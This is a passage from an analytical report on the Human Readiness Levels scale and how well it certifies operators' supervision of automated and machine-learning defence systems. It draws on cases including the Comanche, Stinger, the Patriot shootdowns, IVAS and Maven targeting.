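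At HRL 3, the project has a proof of concept, a rough and incomplete demonstration that the idea can work. Specialists analyse the tasks in detail, compare what the system will demand of people with what people can do, and write up the results as requirements. They also start work on each HSI domain, including manpower and training. By the end of the level, the system's overall requirements include human-centred requirements, and the project has a plan for the remaining human systems work and specialists engaged to carry it out.

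This is the most important early level for supervision, because the later levels largely check the system against the requirements the programme sets here. If the classifier's requirements cover only how legible the labels are and how long it takes to open a flag, the team can meet them all without finding out how many false labels analysts accept.

### Levels 4 to 6: demonstrations

HRL 4 calls for modelling, tests of parts of the task, and trade studies, which compare design options against set criteria. Fidelity is still low, so the team might show colleagues static mock-ups of two screens, one with the classifier's label beside the picture and one that hides the label until the analyst has looked at the picture, and count the errors they make with each. The evidence is a test report that compares the options and recommends design features.

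Well-kept design files can supply much of what a programme needs for the first four levels, before anyone outside the team has used the system. Handley and colleagues compared the 39 questions for these levels with "human views", a set of models that record users' tasks, roles, limits, training and so on as part of a system's design files. They found matches for all but four of the questions.

At HRL 5, the team evaluates prototypes in simulations of parts of the real mission, and participants must now be independent of the designers. For the classifier, serving analysts might work through a queue of recorded flags on a prototype, without the phone calls and other duties of a real shift. To move on, the team needs a test report with design recommendations, and updated findings for every relevant HSI domain.

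The draft accepted participants at HRL 5 who were only "more representative" of the intended users. In December 2023, after an ANSI audit, HFES (2023) proposed a stricter rule, under which representative users must take part from HRL 5 onward and samples of convenience, such as students, retired operators and members of the design team, are "no longer acceptable". Comments closed in January 2024. A buyer who relies on this rule should check that the edition cited in the contract contains it, or write it into the contract separately.

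Even then, the team decides which characteristics make a user representative. If the team counts imagery training but not experience, a group of only experienced users would qualify as representative.

HRL 6 is a much harder test. A working prototype must go through the full range of tasks and scenarios, including emergencies and abnormal events, in either a realistic simulation or the actual environment. The participants must now fully match the intended users. Opinions still count, but the draft emphasises objective measures of performance. The programme finishes this level with those measurements, a test report, and a working method for tracking human problems after fielding. Any later design changes should be small.

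The classifier's team would obviously include a network failure and a flood of flags among the abnormal events. But it could in good faith leave out an afternoon on which the classifier confidently labels every water tanker a missile truck, because nothing on the screen would look abnormal. The team could then still report that it had tested emergencies.

### Levels 7 to 9: full-scale testing and service

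From HRL 7, representative users must operate the final development version, with its real hardware and software, in an operational environment, because a simulation is no longer enough. Engineers have largely frozen the design by this point, so the specialists mostly check whether earlier changes worked rather than recommend new ones. According to the draft, they verify that the system meets the human performance measures and requirements from the earlier levels, that the designers have adopted the recommended fixes, and that the result follows the chosen guidelines. Their report on these checks is the evidence for leaving the level.

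HRL 8 repeats the tests with the production version and is the last chance to correct anything before fielding. Under the level's draft name, the programme had to test, validate and approve "total human-system performance". The published name replaces that phrase with "human systems design", and "validated" with "verified". The change matters for a certificate because engineers usually use "verify" for checking a system against its written requirements and "validate" for checking it against what its users need, so the new name describes a weaker finding. The practical difference may be small, since Handley and colleagues' description of the level still calls for verifying human performance with the production system.

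The name also refers to "mission operations" while the description refers to "a representative environment", so a supplier could reasonably argue that a good exercise is enough.

A system should leave HRL 8 with its remaining human problems resolved and with approval for full production. But if it still fails a high-priority item or a key performance parameter (one of the programme's most important requirements), the draft requires the specialists to work out a "mutually agreeable path forward" with the engineers. Negotiating makes sense in a development team, but an assessor deciding whether to sign a certificate needs to know whether it happened, because the team may have accepted a plan to improve the training in place of meeting a threshold.

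At HRL 9, the highest level, the intended users operate the system in service across its operational envelope, meaning the tasks and conditions in which it can work safely. Evidence continues to come from monitoring, in which specialists collect errors, accidents, user problems and training results. They also take part in upgrades to confirm that people can still use the system well.

Monitoring of this kind works best for failures that people notice. Analysts complain about a confusing menu, and someone files a report when a vehicle crashes. But when an analyst accepts a false label, there is usually no record, because no one knows the label was wrong. The unit would have to recheck a sample of accepted labels against better evidence, such as later pictures from another sensor, to find these cases. A programme could meet the general description of HRL 9 with only error reports and surveys,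 but it would then miss most failures of supervision.

### Comparing the human rating with the technology rating

Programmes work out the two ratings separately and present them together at major decisions. Ideally, the two match. If the human readiness rating is lower, engineers are settling the design before anyone knows enough about its users.

The draft assigns a level of risk to the gap between a system's TRL and HRL. If the classifier is at TRL 4 and HRL 3, the risk is medium. Its components work together in the laboratory, and the team has written human-centred requirements but hasn't finished testing mock-ups. Fixing this takes little work, because the team can finish those tests while the screens are still easy to change.

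Now suppose the programme continues without the specialists until the classifier is at TRL 8 and HRL 5. Engineers have completed the system and shown that it works, but analysts have only used a prototype on part of the job. No one has measured their performance across the full range of scenarios or watched them use the real software in a working intelligence cell. The draft rates this risk very high. The programme can then only delay the system, field it anyway, or try to make up for its faults with training.

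The draft's text and chart disagree on the cases between these. In the text, a lag of one level is high risk from TRL 6 onward, and a lag of two or more levels is very high risk, because the design is about to freeze. The chart shows lower risk for three combinations. TRL 6 with HRL 5 is only medium risk, and TRL 6 with HRL 4 and TRL 7 with HRL 5 are only high risk. A programme deciding whether to freeze its design could easily be in one of these positions, so a buyer should take the risk category from the final standard, not the draft.

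*Implications of Human Reliability Analysis for Human Readiness Levels* (Boring, 2022) gives an example from nuclear power. A company may finish the hardware of a new reactor before working out how people will run it, but the regulator can't license the reactor until operators have shown that they can run it. A defence buyer often has no outside regulator to stop the programme at that point.

A system's human rating can also be higher than its technology rating. In software this is often harmless, because people can test a mock-up long before the program behind it exists. The draft allows HRL 4 or 5 with technology still at TRL 2 or 3, but it rules out HRL 7 until the real system is ready. Boring warns about "Wizard of Oz" demonstrations, in which the developers simulate features that don't exist yet. If a hidden colleague draws the boxes in place of the classifier, analysts will practise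 on mistakes that a person thought of making, and the trained model's mistakes may be quite different. A human rating that is ahead of the technology is therefore less reassuring for a machine-learning system than the draft's chart suggests.

Handley and colleagues point out that human readiness can also fall behind technology readiness when a buyer puts an existing technology to a new use. This is likely to be common with AI. Suppose a supplier offers a vision model that has counted lorries at ports for years and describes it as TRL 9. No intelligence analyst has used it to look for missile trucks, so its human rating for that job might be 2 or 3. Strictly, its technology rating should fall as well, since nobody has proved it in this environment, but the supplier has little reason to mention that. The buyer should ask for both ratings to be reassessed for the new job.

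### Who gives the rating and what they can change

Handley and colleagues write that using the scale requires at least one qualified human systems expert "on the design and development team". That expert answers the questions, estimates the level, writes a justification and reports it to managers. These experts typically have an advanced degree or certificate in human factors or a related field, and may also hold a professional certification.

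A rater inside the team sees problems early and knows which test results to distrust. But the rater may also work for the supplier, alongside the people whose work is under review. From HRL 5 onward, test participants must be independent of the design team, but the draft doesn't require the same of the rater who interprets their results.

The same experts may tailor the standard to their mission, as long as they follow accepted practice in the field. The draft doesn't list anything they must keep, so an expert under pressure could drop a difficult scenario as irrelevant and then award the level. A buyer can reduce this risk by asking for the rating to come with a list of everything the expert removed and why.

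It's also unclear how binding the exit criteria are. See (2020) presented a plan, early in the committee's drafting, that required each level ("shall") but only recommended the activities, guidance and exit evidence ("should"). The January 2021 draft put its exit criteria in an appendix marked "informative", which in standards language means guidance. The final edition also has an appendix of guidance on the levels. A supplier could probably claim to follow the standard without producing all the recommended evidence, unless the contract requires it.

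### Completed work and good performance

DeLuca said in the Department of Defense's announcement of the adoption that the scale "validates technology is ready for our warfighters to use safely". This goes further than the standard, since a rating mainly records completed activities. Handley (2025), in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)*, acknowledges that the data behind a rating depend on the organisation's existing policies. A rating of 7 from an organisation with a strict testing policy could therefore rest on far better evidence than a 7 from one with a loose policy.

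The scale involves more than paperwork, because a programme has to choose measures at HRL 2, turn them into requirements at HRL 3 and show at HRL 7 that the system meets them. However, the programme sets its own targets. Two classifiers could both reach HRL 8, one after its analysts caught 95 per cent of false labels against a target of 90, and the other after its analysts caught 55 per cent against a target of 50.

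No single target would suit every technology, but Boring suggests that human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how often people make mistakes, could supply acceptable limits for particular systems. One such method, SPAR-H, starts from a basic error rate and multiplies it by factors for poor conditions. Boring's example starts at one error in 1,000. A highly complex task multiplies the rate by 5 and a missing or misleading interface by 50:

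0.001 × 5 × 50 = 0.25

The operator then fails one time in four. Boring adds that such estimates are very uncertain. SPAR-H comes from nuclear power, where displays usually show measurements, so its factors may not suit an operator whose display shows a model's prediction.

Boring's other argument for modelling is that good performance is hard to prove by testing. If operators fail once in 10 attempts, testers need 29 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, but if operators fail once in 1,000, testers need about 3,000. The draft favours modelling mainly at the lower levels, whereas Boring would use it at every level to identify dangerous scenarios and then test those with people. This is sensible as long as the model only guides the choice of tests. If it replaces them, the buyer has only a prediction of how operators will perform, and the certificate has to be based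 on measured performance.

HFES's *Proposed Standard* may eventually fill some of the gap. It outlines a separate standard for testing human-AI systems across the readiness levels, with sections on scenarios, methods and measures.

A single number can also hide uneven progress. The classifier's screen might have passed every test for HRL 7 while the work on manpower stopped at HRL 3 because nobody had decided how many analysts would work each shift. A strict rater would give the system a 3, which understates the work on the screen. A lenient rater would give it a 6 or a 7, and the manager would never hear about the staffing problem, which may make supervision impossible. The scale's developers, including See, consider the single number its main benefit because busy executives will read it. They are probably right, but an assessor should also ask for the answers to the individual questions.

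### Whether raters agree

If two competent experts could give the same classifier a 5 and a 7 for human readiness, comparing that rating with its technology rating would be nearly useless. The scale's developers therefore ran a small test, which Salazar and colleagues describe. Members of the working group each read an account of a past project with a known human factors problem and independently picked the first question on the scale that would have revealed it. The researchers then compared their choices with the answer of one expert on the case, which they treated as correct.

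Salazar and colleagues do not report the number of raters or the result. They say that all the raters knew the field but varied in how well they knew the scale, and they cite earlier research in which reliability was lower when raters were new to a tool and improved with training.

Even a good result would have been limited evidence, because the raters belonged to the group developing the scale and had only one case, which they knew from the start contained a problem. An assessor on a live programme has to decide whether there is a problem, using incomplete evidence from people who want a high rating. Finding the right question is also a different task from choosing a level between 1 and 9.

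The researchers measured agreement with an index called r_wg, which compares the spread of the raters' answers with the spread expected if they had answered at random:

r_wg = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance expected from random answers)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The index can be high even when raters disagree about something important. Suppose five experts rate the classifier 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7. The variance of their ratings is 0.7. Random choices among nine levels would have a variance of about 6.7, so r_wg is about 0.9, which most readers would take as strong agreement. But if the classifier is at TRL 7, the rating of 7 means low risk, while the other four ratings mean high or very high risk. A useful study would report how often raters chose the same level, especially around HRL 5 to 7, where a programme decides whether to freeze the design.

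About 15 members of the group also took part in workshops to test whether the scale was easy to use. They practised on one past case, worked through the ergonomic problems of a Coast Guard craft, first alone and then in small groups, and filled in a standard ten-question usability survey. Salazar and colleagues don't report those scores either.

Some other evidence supports the scale. The working group compared its contents with four existing standards and guides, including SAE's HSI standard and a US nuclear review model, and found that they covered similar topics. The group also applied the scale to past projects that members knew first-hand, to see how early the scale would have exposed each problem. *Setting standards* reports that Pamela Savage-Knepshield, one of the scale's main users, has applied it to four Army artillery software programmes. Another early trial, *Evaluating the Utility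 of Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)*, set out to rate a live acquisition programme from its existing HSI assessment.

The comparison with other standards is good evidence that the scale covers the right topics. The past projects are weaker evidence, because the people who applied the scale to them already knew what had gone wrong. The same is true of those who now say it would have caught the Stinger missile's problems. None of this work tests whether operators make fewer mistakes with higher-rated systems than with lower-rated ones. Handley and colleagues, who include the scale's lead author and its best-known Army user, themselves call for more research into the benefits of combining the scale with human views. Until someone runs the comparison, a high HRL is a reason to think a programme took its users seriously, but the buyer still has to measure how many errors those users catch.

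## What past defence programmes show about human-factors requirements

The US Army has written human-factors requirements into weapons programmes since the 1980s, decades before anyone published a human readiness scale. Some of those programmes reportedly produced large savings, others led to deaths, and official investigators have examined several of them. If operators failed because nobody wrote a requirement to prevent that failure, the remedy is a better contract. If people ignored the requirement, an official needs the power to stop the programme. If the programme met the requirement and it made no difference, a different kind of requirement is needed.

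### MANPRINT and the Comanche helicopter

GAO warned in *Effectiveness of U.S. Forces Can Be Increased Through Improved Weapon System Design* (1981) that US forces could not adequately operate, maintain or support all of their weapons. General Maxwell Thurman, then the Army's head of personnel, later asked researchers to work backwards through four recent systems to find where their developers had neglected soldiers. The Army's MANPRINT programme grew out of the same concerns. Mitch Howell, an Army specialist quoted in *Army's MANPRINT Puts Humans on Par With Technology* (Garamone, 1998), described the pattern the Army wanted to break, in which designers got success rates of 90 per cent in the laboratory but soldiers surrounded by smoke and gunfire came nowhere close.

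The Comanche, a light reconnaissance and attack helicopter, became the programme's showpiece. In choosing a contractor, the Army gave 17.5 per cent of the marks to MANPRINT and training, and another 17.5 per cent to reliability and logistics. Together, these counted for as much as the technical design. Bidders for the helicopter's T800 engine had to offer one that required no more mechanics, and no higher skills, than before. Booher (1997), in *Human Factors Integration*, argues that a company could win or lose the contract on such criteria.

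The requirements changed the design. Analysts used a workload model to predict how often a mission would overload the crew. Without automation, the model predicted 263 overloads for a lone pilot and 43 for a crew of two. With automation, it predicted ten for a lone pilot and none for two, so the Army chose two seats even though the second seat would add 12 per cent to maintenance work. Designers also cut the steps for reporting a target to five, from 34 in an older scout helicopter. Mechanics could service the T800 engine without torque wrenches, and Booher puts the reduction in training at up to 40 per cent. The U.S. Army's *The MANPRINT Program*, a promotional page, adds that the engine surpassed the Army's requirements for reliability and ease of maintenance.

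In 1995 Minninger, Skonieczny and Yawn calculated that MANPRINT would save the Army $3.29 billion over the Comanche's 20-year life: $2.67 billion from needing fewer people, $440 million from personnel and training, and $180 million from safety. They also projected that the design would prevent 91 deaths and 116 disabling injuries. Their data came from records kept by the manufacturer, Boeing-Sikorsky, and the Army's own Comanche office. Army officials later repeated the $3.29 billion figure, as did Booher, whose account of the savings is the best known. He had directed the Army's MANPRINT office, so he too had a stake in the savings.

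The baseline is a bigger problem than the authorship. The analysts compared the Comanche with the two older helicopters it would replace, the OH-58 Kiowa and the AH-1 Cobra, rather than with a Comanche designed without MANPRINT. Some of the savings credited to MANPRINT might therefore have come with any modern helicopter. The analysts took maintenance hours for the old aircraft from an Army regulation. For the Comanche, they used the hours the Army had required, so the estimate depends on the helicopter meeting its specification. Booher concedes that the analysts could not always separate the effect of human factors work from that of related disciplines. He also gives two rates of return for the same $3.29 billion, 44 to 1 and 122 to 1, depending on which costs he counts.

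The Army never fielded the Comanche, so the savings and the 91 lives remained projections. *Canceling Comanche* (Carafano, 2004) reports that the Army had spent almost $7 billion on development when it announced the cancellation on 23 February 2004. An Army general later told Breaking Defense (2021) that the programme had cost about $9 billion, adjusted for inflation, and produced two prototypes.

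The cancellation isn't evidence against MANPRINT either. The Department of Defense's inspector general described a history of funding problems, changing requirements and technology issues, and GAO had found that the estimated cost of each helicopter rose more than 40 per cent after the Army cut its planned order from 2,096 to 1,292. The Comanche is good evidence that a buyer who includes users' needs in the scoring criteria gets a different design, but whether that design would have saved money or lives is unknown. The T800 might offer a better test, because a version of it later powered other helicopters, including the British Wildcat, and their maintenance records could be compared with the original promises.

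Booher's other cases vary in quality. For the Apache Longbow helicopter, the manufacturer analysed five of 80 design fixes and found savings of $16.8 million, which Booher multiplied by 16 to get $268.8 million for all 80. That estimate holds only if the five were typical, and one of the report's own charts labels them "high payoff". The case of the Fox, a vehicle that searches for nuclear, biological and chemical contamination, is more convincing. The Army wanted to cut its crew from four to three, and the programme's test planners thought automation would keep the workload acceptable. After an operational test, however, evaluators judged the vehicle unsuitable and ineffective. Specialists then redesigned the rear workstation for $60,000, and their model predicted missions 12 per cent shorter than with the failed design. The shorter missions were only a prediction, but the test had exposed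 a false assumption about automation while the programme could still act on it.

### The Stinger missile

The Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile for use against low-flying aircraft, is See's example of what happens when developers neglect human readiness. Soldiers needed 18 steps to fire it, and its kill probability was 30 per cent lower with real operators than with the perfect ones the designers had assumed. See's source is a 1986 newspaper story. Two slightly earlier Army studies are better documented, and their findings are more complicated.

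The Army had set a level of effectiveness for the whole weapon, including the gunner. But *Reverse Engineering* (Promisel, Hartel and colleagues, 1985), the study Thurman had asked for, found gaps in the requirements. Nobody had defined "man-portable", for instance, and the analyses meant to keep the gunner's burden reasonable left out some of the gunner's tasks. The Army ran its developmental and operational tests in 1977 and authorised production the next year.

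Nelson, Schmitz and Promisel (1984), in *The Impact of Personnel Quality on STINGER Weapon System Performance*, went back to two sets of field tests, one in flat American country with good visibility and the other in the mountains of West Germany with poor visibility. They separated the gunner from the equipment with a simple product:

System effectiveness = equipment reliability × P(gunner performs every step correctly)

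In Nelson and colleagues' example, if the equipment works 60 per cent of the time and the Army wants the system to succeed 50 per cent of the time overall, the gunner has to get everything right about 83 per cent of the time. The test gunners reached the level they needed in 14 of 27 scenarios, although the study's summary gives 47 per cent, which doesn't match. The testers had picked these gunners for their ability. About 78 per cent of the Army's serving Stinger gunners had lower aptitude scores, and Nelson and colleagues projected that they would fall short in all 27 scenarios.

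That projection is less certain than it looks, because it carries over results from the Redeye, an older missile. It also assumes that all the test gunners were in the upper half of the aptitude range, because the test data did not include their scores. According to Garamone, the first version of the Stinger took too long to aim and fire in service, and its back blast endangered short soldiers, but the Army corrected these faults in later versions. Afghan fighters began shooting down Soviet aircraft with Stingers in 1986, though historians dispute how many, so a weapon can evidently be useful even if it is too complicated for many of its users.

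The Stinger programme did not specify who the gunner would be, so the Army could test the missile with hand-picked soldiers and then issue it to everyone else. Stinger is therefore strong evidence for requiring tests with representative users. It is weaker evidence about supervision, because the gunner's job was to operate the missile, with no need to correct it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

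The Patriot, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, is the closest precedent for supervising a machine-learning system, although engineers wrote its rules by hand. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recalls that the Patriot's engineers adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works in the lower atmosphere, which is far more crowded, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched it on because ballistic missiles left them too little time to control each step.

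This left operators with whatever the machine couldn't handle. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had already reviewed two decades of human factors work on the system in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). He found that the system's developers had paid little attention to which tasks would fall to operators, whether people could do those tasks, or how to train people for them.

Operational tests had repeatedly shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully fix the fault, and training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested whether they could. MANPRINT specialists assessed the system throughout, but concentrated on controls, display symbols and questionnaires, as if it were still a manually operated weapon. When tests did expose human errors, officials usually dismissed them as training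 problems to fix later, and never fixed most of them. Hawley says he urged caution about the automatic mode in 1992 and "got nowhere".

In Iraq in 2003, US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements. Nine were successful engagements against ballistic missiles. In the other two, the system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Three aircrew died. The operators had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire on the Tornado.

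After that first shootdown, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. Then interference created a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired and destroyed the F/A-18. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for failing to stop the engagement. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The standby order matters as much to a buyer as the reprimand, because it added a human check that did not work as its users expected.

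The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, pointed out that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while nine enemy missiles arrived, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. No display could fix this part of the problem. A system that recognised every real missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would still raise about four false alarms alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. An operator who had learned to trust the system because it is right 99.99 per cent of the time would be badly prepared for such a high share of false alarms.

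The Board listed the largely automatic operating style as one problem among several, along with the poor performance of the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft and the isolation of Patriot batteries from other air defences. It also said that the data were often too thin to establish exact causes, and it judged the missile defence as a whole a substantial success. Hawley, an insider whose earlier warning had come true, puts more weight on what he calls automation bias. He has rare knowledge of the system but also a reason to see his warning confirmed in the evidence. Both nevertheless conclude that operators needed more control.

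In 2006 the Army tested new software and a larger command post that it had designed partly to correct these faults. Crews completed their training events but missed their performance targets, and simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft still happened far too often. Army evaluators concluded that the upgraded system demanded more of operators than the current training standard prepared them for. Those who requested its release to units mostly ignored these findings. Hawley attributes this partly to testers classifying soldier performance as a support issue rather than a system performance issue.

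The Patriot case fits all the explanations. The Army had no requirement to show that operators could catch a misclassified aircraft, officials ignored warnings from tests, and two decades of MANPRINT assessments had little effect. The case shows that a programme can employ human factors specialists for 20 years without measuring the operator's ability to correct the machine, though it can't show how many friendly aircraft better supervision would have saved.

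### The collision of USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned across the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. The Navy had replaced the ship's mechanical bridge controls with touch screens that let several stations take over the steering or the engines. In 2019 Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the Navy's shipbuilding programmes, told USNI News that shipbuilders had considerable influence over bridge design because no particular specification covered it. When the Navy surveyed crews about the controls after the collision, they most often asked for physical throttles.

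The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the accident in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019). The captain saw the helmsman struggling to manage course and speed together and ordered another sailor to take over the engine controls. In doing so, the crew accidentally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman reported that the ship had lost steering, but the rudders still worked and were now controlled from the other station. The second sailor then slowed only one propeller shaft, because the screen no longer linked the two throttles, and the ship turned harder towards the tanker. The sequence lasted about three minutes.

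The crew noticed at once that something was wrong, but ran out of time without understanding what it was. They would have passed any test that measures only whether operators spot a fault.

The Navy had no specification requiring anyone to test the transfer with an ordinary crew under pressure. The Safety Board found that the screens' design made the errors more likely, but it gave the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to inadequate training and procedures. Some of the sailors on watch had come from another ship with different controls. One accident can't separate the effects of design and training, but a buyer has to test the two together anyway.

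### The Army's IVAS headset

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) is a headset that lays maps, night vision and thermal images over a soldier's view. Microsoft began developing it for the Army in 2018, and in 2021 the Army signed a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years.

Unlike the other programmes, IVAS involved users extensively from the start. The Army had soldiers try successive prototypes and collected their opinions. But a 2022 audit by the Defense Department's inspector general found that officials had never defined the minimum level of user acceptance the headset had to reach, so no amount of feedback could cause it to fail the requirement. The inspector general warned that the Army might waste the whole sum on equipment soldiers would not want to use.

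The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation reported that most of the soldiers in a mid-2022 operational test of the IVAS headset had at least one physical symptom, such as headache, eyestrain or nausea. Units also completed their missions more successfully with their existing equipment than with IVAS. Congress refused most of the money for the next batch of headsets and paid for a redesign. In 2025 Anduril, a defence technology company, took over the programme from Microsoft.

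GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the department's costliest weapon programmes, including IVAS. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the department's fast-track pathway between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. IVAS also took this pathway. Most programmes reported using feedback from end users, but few had end-user agreements for development. The weakness that the inspector general found in IVAS could therefore be fairly common, since programmes can collect feedback without being required to act on it.

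Of these cases, IVAS is the best argument for operational testing. The programme had consulted soldiers without much effect, but a comparison with their old equipment, together with a Congress willing to withhold money, helped stop a bad version from reaching the whole force. However, soldiers can easily report discomfort. If the headset had occasionally marked a friendly soldier as an enemy, they might have liked it and never noticed the error.

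### Maven and the strike on Minab

By 2026, Maven had grown from a project for analysing drone footage into software that helps commanders choose targets. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, through the software company Palantir's Maven system during the war with Iran that began on 28 February. Together, the systems generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This was more than double the tempo at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On average:

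86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000 targets ≈ 86 seconds per target

This number is the average gap between targets. The time a person spent on each one depends on how many people were working. If 100 reviewers were on duty at all times and three had to check each target, each could have spent 48 minutes on it. With ten reviewers on duty, the time falls to less than five minutes. Planners may also have examined many of the targets months before the war. The department has not published how many people reviewed each target, how long they took or how many targets they rejected. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the review was careful or a formality.

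The tempo may rise further. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Maven that puts the system's capacity at 5,000 targets a day, or one every 17 seconds. To keep the same review time per target, the military would need five times as many reviewers, which would cancel much of the staff savings that make such software attractive.

During the war, a US strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports Palantir's position that there is no evidence its software was at fault. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, 2026) reports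 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The reported causes would point to different failures of supervision. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer who compared the recommendation with the same old records would have found that they agreed, however long the check took. Only newer evidence from a separate source could have revealed the error. If someone gave a warning and others ignored it, the failure came after people noticed the problem, in the decision or the time it took to act. If reviewers relied too much on AI, they would have had better evidence available but deferred to the machine, as people have in laboratory experiments on automation bias.

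Even if Palantir is right about its software, that doesn't settle the matter, because operators can place too much trust in a program that correctly displays an old record. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The Minab strike is consistent with that view but can't yet confirm it. The public record doesn't include the standard that reviewers had to meet or any test of how many bad targets they caught, so we can't tell whether the requirement was missing, ignored or met without effect.

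### How far to trust the record

Advocates tend to write up the successes, while investigators write up the failures. A programme without accidents may leave nothing to study, whether it took great care over its operators or was careless and lucky. In *The F119 Engine*, Liu, Valerdi and colleagues present a fighter engine as a success for human systems integration, but note that few successes have been documented in the context of systems engineering. In 2010, McQuinn, an industry specialist who favours the approach, told a conference that it still had "a credibility and funding problem" after 24 years.

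*Human Systems Engineering and Program Success* (Algarín, 2016) is the nearest thing to a comparison across programmes. Algarín measured the share of words related to human systems integration in 546 documents from 16 major weapons programmes, and tested whether that share predicted cost overruns, delays or performance failures. A higher share of words about manpower, personnel and training was associated with lower odds of delay and, on two of the four cost measures, lower odds of overruns. On another cost measure, it was associated with higher odds of overruns. None of the word groups predicted performance failures.

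Even the positive results are weak. The best of the six models scored 0.14 on a fit statistic where 1 would be perfect, and Algarín used a lenient threshold for statistical significance. The word list included "management", "operational" and "role", which could appear in almost any defence document. Many documents also came from the same programme, so they were not independent evidence. Staff on a well-run programme might both finish on time and write more about its people, without one causing the other.

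A fair trial would compare similar programmes that differed mainly in how seriously they took human factors, using the same measures of operator performance for each. No one has run such a trial, and perhaps no one will, because so few major weapons programmes start in any year. Trials of particular requirements are more practical. In the IVAS test, soldiers did missions with the new equipment and with the old. A buyer could use the same method to compare two systems, two displays or two training courses.

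The failures are more useful than the successes because a single case can refute a general assumption. The Patriot case is enough to show that operators don't reliably make up for a machine's known faults. Even if the Comanche programme had been flawless, it would not have shown that MANPRINT works elsewhere. Assessors can also base tests on the failures. They could give today's operators a friendly aircraft that the system labels as a missile, a control that moves to another station without warning, or a target record that is several years out of date, and count how many operators correct the problem in time.

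## Where machine learning breaks the scale's assumptions, and how it could be adapted

The Patriot misclassified aircraft in one operational test after another, so its operators could be trained to expect that fault. A single update to a machine-learning system can remove one fault and introduce another. The HRL scale is better suited to systems whose faults are stable, because it relies on six assumptions that are weaker or false for systems that learn from data.

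### The design stops changing

In HFES's 2021 draft, the engineering design is "essentially frozen" at HRL 7, and changes at HRL 8 are limited to the minimum needed to meet the specification. After fielding, the system stays at HRL 9 for as long as people use it. Machine-learning developers, however, expect to keep retraining and replacing their models, and the Pentagon's 30-day target for new commercial models is based on the same expectation.

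The draft has a procedure for upgrades. In one of its examples, a helmet display for pilots that has reached HRL 9 gets better optics and more information on the visor. The upgrade starts again at HRL 1, where specialists ask whether the extra information creates new risks. They model the pilots' workload at HRL 4, use simulators at HRL 5 and 6, and put the display in a real cockpit at HRL 7. They can reuse earlier analyses, so each level should take less time than before.

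That procedure suits hardware that changes every few years. But if the shortened cycle takes ten weeks and the supplier of the drone-image classifier replaces its model every four weeks, the specialists' finished report will describe a model two versions older than the one analysts are using.

Yalim and Handley (2025), in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, suggest revisiting the levels after every "significant update". They would also keep a model card for each version, a document about the model that, in their proposal, also reports how usable and understandable people find it. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, set a stricter rule for their own scale, under which any change to a component of the deployed version sends it back to level 7 or earlier. Engineers then compare the new model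 with its predecessor on a fixed "golden dataset".

A comparison of models can't show whether operators still catch the errors. Suppose the old classifier raises 50 wrong flags in every 1,000. Forty are easy to spot, and analysts catch 36 of them. Ten are hard, and they catch four. The catch rate is 80 per cent. An update then removes 30 of the easy errors and none of the hard ones. Analysts who are exactly as skilled as before now catch nine of the ten easy errors and four of the ten hard ones:

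13 ÷ 20 = 65%

The update is an improvement because seven errors now get through instead of ten. But a certificate stating a catch rate of 80 per cent is now false, and nobody could have found this out from the golden dataset.

Adapting the scale means tying each rating to one version of the model and retesting operators after any update that could change the model's errors. This is practical if the buyer controls when updates arrive, but not if the model keeps learning in service, because then there is no stable version to test. Yalim and Handley accept that deciding which updates are significant is subjective, especially for models that keep learning.

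### Someone can list the tasks

From HRL 6 to HRL 8, testers must cover "the full range of usage scenarios and tasks". A team could list these for the classifier in an afternoon, but nobody can list them all for a chatbot that summarises the classifier's flags, because the commander can type anything, including a request to rank the flagged trucks as targets.

In the draft's closest example, engineers adapt a robot built for one mission to crawl over aircraft so that inspectors can look for metal fatigue remotely. The programme has to complete all nine levels for the new job, though it may complete some quickly. That is manageable for one new job, but a general-purpose model with as many users as GenAI.mil is meant to have will be given new jobs faster than anyone can organise tests for them.

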